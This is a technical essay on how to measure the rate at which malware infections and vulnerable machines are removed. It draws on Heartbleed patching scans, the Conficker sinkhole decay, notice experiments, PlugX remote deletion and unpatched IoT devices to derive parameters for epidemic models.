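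If the hazard of removal is constant, starting the measurement late does not bias the rate, because an old infection has the same expected time left as a new one. It does bias the rate if detection triggers removal. Suppose defenders take ten days on average to find a malicious server and one more day to have it switched off. The removal rate is 1 per day if measured from detection, but only 0.09 per day if measured over the server's full mean lifetime of 11 days. The higher rate measures how quickly defenders respond once they find the server, so a spreading model that used it would ignore the ten days in which the server operated undisturbed.

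Where removal does not depend on detection, a study can instead underestimate γ for new infections. If many infections end within hours, for instance because people switch their devices off, most of these will be over before anyone detects them, and the study will mostly follow longer-lived ones.

### Why a control group is needed

Researchers cannot tell from a removal rate alone what caused the removals, because some infections would have ended anyway through reboots, routine updates or device replacement. To credit an intervention with part of γ, they need to know how fast infections end without it.

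Timing alone is weak evidence that a notice caused a cleanup. Rodríguez and colleagues report that QSnatch victims cleaned their devices soon after their provider notified them, but the provider could keep sending notices for as long as an infection persisted. With enough notices, almost any cleanup will come shortly after one, even if the notices have no effect.

Çetin and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning customers with Mirai to quarantine, an email or no notice. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were clean, but so were 74% of those who got no notice. These shares correspond to average removal rates of 0.18 and 0.10 per day, so quarantine added about 0.08. Without the control group, the whole 0.18 might have been attributed to quarantine. The study checked whether the difference could be due to chance with the log-rank test, which compares the number of removals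 in each group with the number expected if both had the same hazard throughout.

Vallet and Monnier also had a comparison group, because they had sent reports about only some of the organisations. By November, those organisations had fixed 52% of their serious weaknesses, and the others had fixed 54%. The reports may still have helped, because with 44 weaknesses in one group and 35 in the other, chance could hide a difference of about 20 percentage points. The organisations that received reports also started with more than twice as many serious weaknesses per domain, a difference that random assignment would have made unlikely.

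Notices do work in some settings. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, a randomised experiment with infected websites, found that detailed reports significantly increased cleanup. The effect of a notice must therefore be measured for the particular kind of machine and recipient.

A modeller should use the treated group's total rate if the machines in the model will receive the same intervention, and the control group's rate if nobody will notify or quarantine their owners. For Mirai in that trial, the control group's rate was little more than half the treated group's.

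## Patching: how fast vulnerable machines are fixed

Patching mainly reduces the number of vulnerable machines, and adds to γ only where it also ends an infection. It is easier to observe than cleanup because a scanner can test for many flaws from outside the machine.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, is one of the best-documented cases. It became public on 7 April 2014, when OpenSSL protected a large share of the world's web servers. An attacker could send a server a short test message, called a heartbeat request, that overstated its length. The server replied with up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which could contain passwords or the private key that proves the server's identity.

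### The Heartbleed scans

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, tested servers by sending a heartbeat request of zero length, which read no private memory. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL answered the request and patched versions ignored it. The scans began on 9 April, two days after disclosure, and covered servers that offer HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. One series of scans followed the million most popular websites, and the other drew a new random sample of 1% of all public IPv4 addresses every eight hours. Because each sample was new, the second series shows the share of servers that were vulnerable at each scan, but not how long any one server stayed vulnerable.

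Because of a bug, the scanner recorded a server as safe when a test timed out, instead of recording no result. To estimate the error, the researchers compared two scans of the whole address space. In the scan of 1 May, 24% of hosts might have timed out, and 44% of those appeared safe, so at most 10.5% of the results were wrong. In the scan of 24 April, 6.5% of hosts appeared safe but tested vulnerable a week later. Hardly anyone removes a patch, so these were errors too. The scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers, with no pattern by address.

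If scans miss a constant share of vulnerable servers, the measured rate of decline is unaffected, just as it is when a sinkhole log records a constant share of infected machines. Even if the miss rate had risen from 6.5% to 10.5% between late April and early June, this would explain only about a seventh of the decline in those weeks. The same error would badly distort an estimate based on individual servers. With three scans a day and an independent 6.5% chance of a miss each time, a server that stays vulnerable has a 76% chance of appearing safe at least once in a week. When following individual servers, Durumeric and colleagues counted one as patched only if it tested safe repeatedly.

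### From a half-life of days to one of months

Much of the patching happened before the first scan. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the HTTPS sites in the top million were vulnerable to Heartbleed at disclosure. The upper figure assumes that every site with affected server software and heartbeat support had the flaw. The lower one counts only sites with newer encryption features that OpenSSL introduced along with the flaw. Two days after disclosure the share was 11.5%, which implies a half-life of one to two days. The largest sites were patched even faster. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, and only five still were 22 hours after disclosure. Attackers were about as quick, and the first attempt to exploit the flaw on the networks the researchers monitored came 21 and a half hours after disclosure.

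Between 9 April and 4 June, the vulnerable share of the top million fell from 11.5% to 3.1%. Among all HTTPS hosts it fell from 6.0% to 1.9%. A single constant rate fitted to those last two values has a half-life of 34 days, but it fits no part of the curve well because the decline slowed sharply after the first two weeks. The share fell from 6.0% to 2.6% in the first 14 days (0.060 per day, a half-life of about 12 days), then took 42 days to fall from 2.6% to 1.9% (0.0075 per day, a half-life of about 93 days). Extrapolating the first rate to 4 June would give a vulnerable share of 0.2%, about a ninth of the measured share.

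Even the 12-day half-life depends heavily on a few companies. When the scans began, ten networks held 57% of the vulnerable hosts but less than 9% of all HTTPS hosts, and most of the ten belonged to hosting companies. In 24 hours on 22 and 23 April, the worldwide share of vulnerable hosts dropped from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because Minotavar Computers, ZeXoTeK, Euclid Systems and Vivid Hosting patched their machines in bulk. Before that drop, the half-life was 34 days.

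The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a rate treat each removal as a separate event. The scans covered an estimated 2 million vulnerable hosts, but four companies' decisions produced about two-thirds of the fortnight's decline (measured on a logarithmic scale). The fitted rate would have been quite different if those companies had acted in the first week or waited until May. A modeller who uses this rate should also try the rate without the bulk patching.

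The slowdown in patching would greatly prolong an outbreak. Heartbleed only leaked memory, but suppose a worm exploited a flaw that owners patched on the same schedule, and its reproduction number R was 3 on 9 April. Ignoring the targets the worm itself uses up, R falls in proportion to the share of machines still vulnerable. If patching continued at the first fortnight's rate, R would reach 1 after 18 days. With the measured slowdown, R would fall to 1.3 after 14 days but would not reach 1 until about day 49. If R had started above 3.2, patching alone would not have brought it below 1 by 4 June.

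### A second set of counts

Robert Graham of Errata Security ran his own internet scans for servers vulnerable to Heartbleed. *Despite patching efforts 300K servers are still vulnerable to Heartbleed* (Constantin, 2014) reports that he found 615,268 shortly after disclosure and 318,239 a month later. *Two Months Later, Heartbleed is Still a Major Issue* (Nextgov, 2014) reports his June count of 309,197. The half-life was about 32 days between the first two counts and at least two years between the second and third.

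These counts are hard to compare because Graham's first scan found 28 million servers that supported encryption and his second found only 22 million, according to Silicon Republic's *300k servers worldwide still vulnerable to Heartbleed a month after discovery* (2014). Help Net Security's *A month after Heartbleed, many servers are still vulnerable* reports that he suspected networks had noticed his scan and blocked it before it finished, or that congestion at his internet provider had reduced the numbers. If the missing 6 million servers were like the rest, the vulnerable share fell by 34% in the month, compared with a 48% fall in the raw count, and the half-life was 50 days. If the networks that blocked him were also quicker to patch, the true fall was between 34% and 48%.

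Graham's first count was also less than a third of the 2 million vulnerable hosts that Durumeric and colleagues estimated for 9 April, so a rate calculated from a count in one series and a later count in the other would be meaningless. In both series, the number of vulnerable hosts fell substantially in the first weeks and very little after that.

Newly vulnerable servers can hide some of the continued patching. Help Net Security also describes scans by Yngve Pettersen, a developer at Opera Software, in which 20% of the servers vulnerable about a month after disclosure had tested safe earlier. Some had probably changed address. In other cases, Pettersen thought, administrators alarmed by the publicity had replaced an old, unaffected version of OpenSSL with a newer one that contained the flaw. He later withdrew his findings about one make of server because of a measurement error, so the 20%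 figure suggests that new cases occurred but doesn't reliably measure how many.

### What a notice added

Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the organisations responsible for servers that were still vulnerable. They left out printers, storage devices and other embedded systems, which made up 56% of the vulnerable hosts, because many owners had no way to patch them. They also left out about 60,000 hosts registered to Amazon or RIPE, the European address registry, because neither organisation manages those machines directly. That left about 150,000 servers. The researchers randomly divided the contact addresses into two groups, wrote to one on 28 April and the other on 7 May, and scanned the servers every eight hours.

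After one day, 20.6% of the notified contacts had begun patching, compared with 10.8% of those not yet notified. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the rate was 47% higher in the notified group. The second group caught up once it was notified, and about 57% of each group had reacted within a couple of weeks. Because the groups were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the notices sped up patching. The experiment can't show whether they raised the final share of contacts that patched, because by then both groups had been notified.

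The percentages count contacts, and a contact counted as "begun" if at least one of its servers was patched. At the plateau rate of 0.0075 per day, a single server has a 5.8% chance of being patched within eight days. If servers behaved independently, a contact with five of them would have a 26% chance of counting as begun, close to the 26.8% in the group without a notice. Treating that 26.8% as the share of servers patched would give a rate of 0.039 per day, about five times the plateau rate. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the effect of notices but does not provide a patching rate for servers.

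Seventeen contacts answered a short survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed and had taken some action. When explaining why some servers were still unpatched, they most often said that they did not control them directly or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is tiny and includes only people willing to reply, but it suggests that more publicity would have made little difference to organisations like these.

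### When the patch is only part of the remedy

In 2008 researchers discovered that the version of OpenSSL in Debian, a popular form of Linux, had been generating predictable keys for more than a year. An attacker could compute every possible private key in advance. Patching the software did not replace a server's existing weak key, so its administrator also had to generate a new one and usually obtain a new certificate, the signed document that ties a key to a website's name.

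In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) checked more than 50,000 servers daily for about six months, starting four days after the Debian weak-key flaw was announced. They found 751 servers with weak keys, and 30% of these still had them at the end, which is an average replacement rate of 0.0070 per day and a half-life of 100 days. In earlier studies of conventional flaws, patching had a fast phase with a half-life of 10 to 20 days. In one of those studies, there was a wave of patching after the announcement and another after a worm appeared, and each had almost stopped after a month. Replacement of the Debian keys had no such burst and was still going on after five or six months.

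Some of that replacement would have happened anyway, because certificates expire. Of all the servers in the survey, 34% changed theirs during the study. If the affected servers had the same background turnover, it accounts for about a third of the measured rate. Yilek and colleagues also grouped servers that shared a certificate, since one administrator would normally replace it on all of them. Counted this way, 49% remained unfixed, and the half-life rises from 100 days to 168.

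Heartbleed also required owners to replace their certificates, since an attacker might have copied the private key before the patch was installed. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% were patched within a month, but only 10.1% had a new certificate. Of those that changed the certificate, 14% kept the old private key, which left them unprotected if it had been stolen. The daily rates were 0.044 for patching and 0.0036 for certificate replacement, a twelvefold difference. Owners patched Heartbleed faster than they fixed the Debian keys but replaced certificates more slowly, perhaps because they could not be sure that anyone had stolen the key.

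Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues found in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* that owners had replaced about 27% of vulnerable certificates within three weeks. This higher figure includes servers that had been vulnerable at any time, whereas the 10.1% applies only to sites that had failed to patch in the first two days. The slowest to patch were evidently also slow to take the remaining steps. If an intruder can keep using a stolen key or password after the patch, the relevant rate for a model is the rate at which owners complete the last step.

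### Patching speeds in 2025 and 2026

The best recent figures concern flaws that attackers are already using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogues these flaws, and the telecoms company Verizon reports each year on how well organisations fix them. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's 2026 report completely fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

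Neither percentage gives a rate, because a flaw listed in December has had only days to be fixed by the end of the year. A survival curve avoids this problem. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes one based on more than a billion records from Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon. Each record, or instance, is one flaw on one system. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. The average patching rate over those weeks therefore fell by a fifth, from 0.047 to 0.037 per day. About 9% of instances remained with no prospect of an early fix.

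Abbasi also reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, compared with Verizon's 43. Much of the gap may come from the difference between the time to fix one machine and the time to fix all of an organisation's machines. If each machine has a half-life of nine days and an organisation has 20 of them, the median time until all 20 are fixed is 44 days. In that case, using the organisation's completion time in a model of individual machines would make patching look almost five times too slow.

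| Data | Period | Average rate per day | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, popular sites | first 2 days | 0.37–0.78 | 1–2 days |
| Heartbleed, all HTTPS hosts | days 2–16 | 0.060 | 12 days |
| Heartbleed, all HTTPS hosts | days 16–58 | 0.0075 | 93 days |
| Heartbleed, certificates of late patchers | about one month | 0.0036 | 195 days |
| Debian weak keys, servers | about six months | 0.0070 | 100 days |
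| Flaws in CISA's catalogue, 2024 | 28 days after listing | 0.047 | 15 days |
| Flaws in CISA's catalogue, 2025 | 28 days after listing | 0.037 | 18 days |

The recent rates are close to those from Heartbleed's first weeks, but they come from organisations that use a commercial scanning service, which are likely to patch faster than most. The count also starts when CISA lists the flaw, which can be well after disclosure. Qualys sells tools for faster patching, so it has an interest in the conclusion that manual patching has reached its limit.

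Edge devices, such as firewalls and the gateways staff use to connect from home, are directly exposed to the internet and attract many attacks. Verizon's 2025 report found that organisations completely fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws it examined during the year, according to SecurityWeek. Tenable (2025), which analysed 17 of these flaws for Verizon, found that fixes often lagged by months.

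*X.js* (2026) collects flaws in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. At least for these packages, writing the patch is now rarely the slow step. The share of security advisories with no recorded patch fell from 44% in 2021 to 6% in 2026, and 90% of the 2026 patches came out in the 30 days before the advisory. But a published patch may still take a long time to reach vulnerable machines.

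*Aftershock* (2026) tracked fixes from the Linux kernel into Android. In 201 cases where a monthly Android kernel release was at first vulnerable, the fix took a median of 21.5 days to arrive. In all eight cases where the study could observe a fix on a user's phone, the fix took more than 60 days to get there, and in four it took more than 180. Eight cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they exclude devices that never received the fix.

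The kernel release data also include unfixed cases. For the 106 cases that developers had fixed, the median delay after public disclosure of the flaw was 20.9 days. Another 82 were still open, half of them for more than 86 days. The 20.9-day median excludes these open cases, so quoting it alone would repeat the error of averaging only completed lifetimes.

Some servers are hardly ever patched. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-facing copies of Ollama, a program for running AI language models on one's own machine. For each of five known flaws, 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with an outdated version had upgraded by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. For each flaw, 882 to 1,796 new addresses also appeared running versions older than the fix. Counting the disappearances as patches would exaggerate the share fixed at least tenfold. Some of the missing servers may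 have shut down, but others may have moved to a new address with the flaw intact.

### Whether AI has sped up patching or overloaded it

AI systems now find software flaws in great numbers. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the surge from April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model. Publicly disclosed flaws for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found.

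These figures show that there is more to patch and that some organisations are working harder at it, but not how long a typical machine now stays vulnerable. Verizon's 2026 figures don't show this either, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted research (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Lojo's *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027* (2026) gives a forecast rather than a measurement.

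The 2025 data show that the patching rate per machine can fall even as administrators fix more flaws, if their workload grows faster than the number of fixes. By Abbasi's figures, the number of instances of catalogued flaws rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. The number closed within four weeks rose by only about 59%, so a larger share stayed open. If the number of instances now doubled and closures grew by another 59%, 48% of instances would be open after four weeks, and the half-life would lengthen from 18 days to 27. This is only an illustration, since most newly disclosed flaws never enter CISA's catalogue.

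Rushing patches can cause problems that may slow patching further. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US government agencies. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and that the race to fix flaws found by AI can also cause glitches. The US government said that nothing indicated a link between the outages, so they are weak evidence of a general overload.

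They could still make administrators more cautious. Li (2019), in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale*, surveyed and interviewed more than 100 administrators and divided their work on updates into five stages: learning about an update, deciding whether to install it, preparing, deploying it, and handling problems afterwards. AI might shorten several of these stages, but a fear of outages would lengthen the preparation. Patches in the Node.js packages have also grown, from a median of 70 changed lines of code in 2025 to 235 in 2026 (112 if each package is counted once), which leaves more to test. For a model set in 2026 or later, the 2025 rate of 0.037 per day is a reasonable starting value for flaws under active attack on professionally managed machines. The evidence does not yet settle whether the rate has since risen or fallen, so the modeller should test both higher and lower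 values.

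## Cleanup: how slowly Conficker was cleared from computers

Administrators who fix flaws at the 2025 rate of 0.037 per day close half of them in under three weeks. Removing malware already on a machine can take far longer. In the median country Asghari and colleagues studied, the number of computers infected with the Conficker worm took 77 weeks to halve.

Most infection counts depend on the actions of both attackers and defenders. A botnet can shrink because owners clean their machines, because its operators lose interest, or because they move it to servers that defenders do not watch. Conficker came close to being a natural experiment on cleanup alone. The patch predated the worm, and from early 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, denied the attackers the domains they needed to send orders. Two small errors by the group in March 2009 let the attackers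 update part of the botnet and use it to sell fake anti-virus software, but the attackers later abandoned it. The group's sinkhole logged most infected machines for almost six years, until September 2014.

The worm could still spread without help from its makers. It copied itself through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords, so patching the original flaw did not fully protect a machine.

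### A loss of 37% a year

The count followed a similar course everywhere, rising quickly, levelling off, typically peaking around the end of 2010 and then falling slowly. No outside event explains the decline. The patches were nearly two years old by then, and police made arrests only in mid-2011, after it had begun. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines and some companies had got reinfection under control.

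They described each country's curve in two parts. Until the peak at time t_P, the number of infected machines follows logistic growth, which slows as the number approaches a ceiling K:

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the number reaches half of K. After the peak, whose height is H, the number decays exponentially:

bots(t) = He^(−γ(t − t_P))

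Asghari and colleagues preferred this curve to an epidemic model because they could not reliably interpret the epidemic model's parameters over six years. The curve fitted all 62 countries closely, with an R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1. Because the curve has two parts, gaps in the early data did not affect the decay estimates. Infections in Pakistan and Ukraine, for example, were already near their peaks when the sinkhole began recording.

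| Countries | Decay rate per week | Loss per year | Half-life | Mean lifetime if nothing new is infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.005 | 23% | 139 weeks | 200 weeks |
| Median | 0.009 | 37% | 77 weeks | 111 weeks |
| Fastest | over 0.013 | over 50% | under 52 weeks | under 75 weeks |

Conficker's decay rate of 0.009 is weekly. Asghari and colleagues describe it as a constant daily percentage, but they multiply it by 52 to get the annual loss. A model that used it as a daily rate would predict a loss of 96% a year. The correct daily rate is 0.0013, about a sixth of the rate at which owners patched Heartbleed in its slow phase.

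The γ in the formula is the rate of net decline, which is removals minus new infections. On the plateau the two were equal, so the worm was still spreading when the decline began. If it had then stopped spreading completely, the removal rate would be 0.009 per week and the average infection would have lasted 111 weeks. The same curve would result if each infection still led to 0.9 new ones, but the removal rate would then be 0.009/(1 − 0.9) = 0.09 per week and the average infection would have lasted only 11 weeks.

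Some spread certainly continued. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports that the security company Trend Micro tallied over 2.5 million infections in 2017. R cannot be calculated from this tally, because a security product may count one machine several times or remove an infection as soon as it arrives. But the continued spread suggests that 0.009 is a lower bound on the removal rate, provided that the share of the botnet visible to the sinkhole stayed constant. The 0.009 figure can be used directly to forecast how fast an old infection will fade, but not in a model that has its own term for new infections.

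### What national anti-botnet centres changed

According to SecurityWeek, the Conficker Working Group considered its inability to clean the infected machines its greatest failure, though it acknowledged that full cleanup may have been an unrealistic goal. Several governments and industry associations tried to organise cleanup nationally. By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had anti-botnet initiatives, and Finland had run a similar scheme since 2005. The centres that run these schemes typically collect records of infected machines and pass them to internet providers, which notify their customers. The centres also offer removal tools and advice.

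Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with the centres cleaned up faster. They used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the countries by decay rate and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-value was 0.54, so if the centres made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than half the time.

The result rules out a dramatic improvement, but with so few centres, the test could easily have missed a moderate one. If decay rates vary between countries with a standard deviation of 0.003 per week, six or seven centres would have had to raise the rate by roughly 40% for the test to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Countries also chose whether to set up a centre, so even a clear difference would have been weaker evidence than one from a randomised trial.

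Asghari and colleagues found that company and university networks, which the centres did not serve, did not hold most of the infections. In Germany, retail internet providers had 89% of the infected machines in 2010 and 82% in 2013, and the change was similarly small in most of the other countries with centres. In the Netherlands, however, the providers' share fell from 72% to 37%, which implies that the number of infected machines declined about 0.0095 per week faster in their networks than in other Dutch networks. That difference is as large as the entire rate of decline in the median country.

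The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own cleanup programmes, so this may be a real effect that did not show up in the national averages. But the other Dutch networks may just have been unusually slow, and a single exception noticed after the analysis is weak evidence.

Alternatively, providers may have received the records and done nothing. Participants in the German and Dutch initiatives said they had passed on the Conficker data. Helping a customer costs a provider money, and a botnet that nobody controlled may not have seemed worth the expense. If so, the study is poor evidence about what notices achieve when customers receive them. The study still counts against the centres, because persuading providers to act was part of their purpose.

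Two North American providers that did notify customers described other obstacles. Some customers repeatedly ignored the notices, and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines. Licensing problems also kept the providers from distributing removal tools, so they had to send customers to various websites. Both providers had done well on peak infections. Asghari and colleagues take this as a sign that the providers' efforts helped, but that is hard to tell without comparable providers that sent no notices.

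Leaving a neutralised infection in place is also risky, because the machine may be open to other malware. Over six weeks, 15% of GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker log, or 6% when matched day by day. Both figures are high compared with the overlap between independent blocklists, which is typically below 1%, although machines that share an address may inflate them. New malware on such neglected machines may well be removed just as slowly.

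### Piracy, development and old PCs

Countries differed much more in how many machines Conficker infected than in how fast that number fell. At the peak, the hourly count of infected addresses ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to over 1% in others, with a median of 0.1%.

To explain these differences, Asghari and colleagues first adjusted for the share of people using Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable systems. They then compared the adjusted peaks with each country's software piracy rate and with an index of ICT development, which covers access to computers and the internet, their use, and people's skills. Together these accounted for 78% of the remaining variation. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy, and countries with low ICT development had peaks 2.2 times as high as those with high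 development. (High and low mean one standard deviation above and below the average.) Piracy may raise the peaks because people with pirated copies of Windows turn off automatic updates for fear of losing their software, which also blocks security patches and Microsoft's malware removal tool.

That analysis did not include the decay rate, so it does not support Asghari and colleagues' conclusion that piracy and ICT development influenced cleanup as well as spread. Their estimates also show that a high peak need not mean slow cleanup, since Belarus had a peak well above the median and the fastest decline of all. The study therefore gives modellers no basis for choosing a lower removal rate for countries with more piracy.

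The researchers examined whether Conficker declined because people replaced infected computers or their operating systems. They used page views on about three million websites to estimate how fast the market share of Windows XP and Vista fell in each country between January 2011 and June 2013. This was only weakly correlated with the decline of Conficker (a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match). In many countries, the worm declined more slowly than XP and Vista did.

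So if owners of infected computers had replaced or upgraded them at the average rate, that alone would have shrunk the botnet faster than all causes combined did in those countries. Asghari and colleagues infer that these owners were less likely than the average consumer to upgrade. New infections could also explain the slow decline, because the worm could have kept infecting the remaining XP machines as others were replaced or upgraded. Market share is also an imperfect measure of retirement. If a country adds 10% more computers in a year and all of them run Windows 7, the share of XP and Vista falls by 9% even if nobody discards an old machine.

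For malware that persists on old PCs, the ordinary replacement rate is a doubtful substitute for a measured removal rate. Infected machines may be replaced more slowly than that rate implies, and it doesn't count machines that are cleaned without being replaced.

### Whether the last infections will ever go

The study found that infections fell by a nearly constant percentage each year, which suggests that the remaining machines would eventually be cleaned. If some machines could never be cleaned, they would make up a growing share of the total and the decline would flatten. At 37% a year, a million infections would fall to one in about 30 years. Hadi Asghari, however, said of the people whose computers were still infected in 2015 that "they might remain infected forever" (quoted by itwbennett in *Cleaning Up Botnets Takes Years, May Never Be Completed*).

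The fit can rule out a group of permanent infections only if the group is fairly large. At the median rate, 17% of the peak number remained when the log ended. If 5% of the infections at the peak had been permanent, they would have made up nearly a quarter of the remainder by then, and the decline would have slowed by about a fifth. If 1% had been permanent, the decline would have slowed by only about 5%, which would be hard to see in noisy data.

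Later worldwide counts are hard to combine into one series because they use different units. In 2011, at least four million addresses a day tried to reach a Conficker server, which SecurityWeek took to mean about two million PCs. In 2015, DomainTools, an internet intelligence company, said that over 700,000 infected addresses were routinely seen. Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* reports a Working Group estimate of over 600,000 around the worm's seventh anniversary that November. Both 2015 numbers are close to what constant decay predicts. Starting from a million in September 2014, an annual loss of 37% would leave about 580,000 in November 2015.

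The decline seems to have slowed by 2019. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives an estimate of as many as 500,000 infected systems, whereas a constant rate of decline would have left about 100,000. If correct, the estimate implies an average loss of only 13% a year since 2014. However, it is an upper figure with no stated method, so it is weak evidence that some computers would stay infected permanently.

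Hong Kong's record is longer and more consistent. HKCERT, the territory's computer emergency response team, reported 565 Conficker addresses in the first quarter of 2019. Its *Hong Kong Security Watch Report 2024 Q1* gives 203 for the first quarter of 2024, up 13% on the previous quarter, and its *香港保安觀察報告2024年第三季* gives 130 for the third quarter. The 2024 figures are the highest daily number of unique addresses in each quarter, so one unusual day can raise them.

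If the 2019 figure uses the same measure, Hong Kong's count fell by 23% a year over five and a half years, which matches the rate in the slow countries in the original study. Hong Kong was not one of that study's 62 countries, so there is no earlier rate to show whether its decline had slowed. But the count was still falling nearly sixteen years after the worm appeared. For infections this old, 0.005 per week is a safer assumption than 0.009.

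### Removal by remote command

Cleanup can be much faster when somebody can order the malware to delete itself. The best-documented recent case is a version of the spying tool PlugX that spreads on USB sticks and that the US government attributes to hackers working for China. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an abandoned internet address that infected machines still contacted for orders. Six months later, 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses were still contacting it each day (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*).

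The PlugX malware had a built-in command for deleting itself. The FBI tested the command and in August 2024 obtained the first of nine warrants to use it on computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. At Conficker's median cleanup rate, only about a sixth of the infections would have been cleared in that time. The number of deletions is not enough to calculate a removal rate, which also depends on how many infected machines the operation missed.

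Outside the United States, legal and administrative obstacles limited the PlugX cleanup more than technology did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infected networks and 22 were interested in remote removal, but only ten went ahead. The campaign sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses, about 6% of the number seen on a typical day before the campaign. At Conficker's median rate of decline, a 6% reduction would take seven weeks.

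The campaign sent almost eleven commands per address, possibly because several infected machines shared an address, some deletions failed, or some machines caught the worm again. Sekoia had also devised a way to clean connected USB drives, but the campaign mostly used a simpler command that did not clean the drives.

An operation like this is better modeled as a one-time drop in infections than as part of a constant γ. The ordinary removal rate stays unchanged, and the infected population is multiplied by 1 − c on the day of the operation, where c is the share of infected machines it cleans. If such operations happen ν times a year on average, they add −ν ln(1 − c) to the long-run annual rate of decline. One operation every two years that cleaned half the infected machines would add 0.35 per year, compared with 0.47 for Conficker's whole decline in the median country. If each operation cleaned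 only 6%, the addition would be 0.03 per year.

The gain lasts only if the machines are not reinfected. Mohammed and colleagues found that Mozi was still spreading through the same old flaws two years after its shutdown. In April 2026, a US operation guarded against reinfection on home and small-office routers whose settings Russian military intelligence had changed to intercept their owners' traffic. The FBI sent commands that restored the settings and blocked the original way in, although the Justice Department notes that an owner can undo these changes by resetting the router to its factory state.

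Attackers who still control a botnet may also resist cleanup. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* describes an operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, whose operators tried and failed to stop the FBI.

Many operations still leave most of the cleanup to the owners of infected computers. At the end of August 2026, investigators and the security company CrowdStrike took control of communications in Sality, a botnet that had been running since 2003. It had over 15,000 endpoints, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*. The machines stayed infected, and Shadowserver began working with internet providers to notify the owners, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

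In November 2026, US authorities and their partners removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers that criminals had used to infect other computers. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that at least 25,000 computers have been infected since 2018. To clean up the computers that still have the malware, the authorities again rely on notices sent through providers. A model of Gootloader would therefore need a sudden drop in the number of infected servers and a much lower removal rate for the other computers.

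## Devices that are never patched: reboots, quarantine and retirement

Computers infected by Conficker could be patched, but many cameras, routers and video recorders never get a patch. Such a device may lose its malware within days and still be vulnerable to new infections for years. A model therefore needs to include both how long one infection lasts, which determines γ, and how long the device stays vulnerable, which determines the size of the susceptible pool.

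### Why the fixes never arrive

Device manufacturers build their products on the software that chip makers supply with their chips, but often fail to update it, according to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, an analysis by the internet-scanning company Censys. One example is Boa, a web server program whose development ended in 2005. In July 2026, more than 500,000 internet hosts still ran it, and over 82,000 of them exposed a connected camera. Owners generally can't replace Boa themselves, because these devices take their software as a single signed package from the manufacturer, which stops issuing packages when it ends support for a model.

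Devices may go unpatched even when an update is available. Trend Micro notes that these devices lack automatic updates and that owners tend to log in only during setup or when something breaks. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* adds that companies sometimes disable the update mechanism to reduce support costs.

Mirai gets into devices by trying a list of factory-set user names and passwords. It doesn't need a software flaw, so the remedy is a new password. Some devices offer no way to set one, as Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) note in *The Thing Doesn't Have a Name*.

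### Removal by switching off

Mirai usually runs only in a device's working memory, which empties when the power goes off. Çetin and colleagues tested this on seven devices, including a camera, a printer, a router and three storage units. They infected each device, rebooted it and found no malware running afterwards, although one device still had a copy of it in permanent storage. With the passwords unchanged, Mirai reinfected most of the devices within an hour, but reinfection was rare among real customers.

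For malware of this kind, γ depends largely on how often people switch their devices off, while the number of susceptible devices depends on further steps such as changing the password.

### Quarantine, email or no notice

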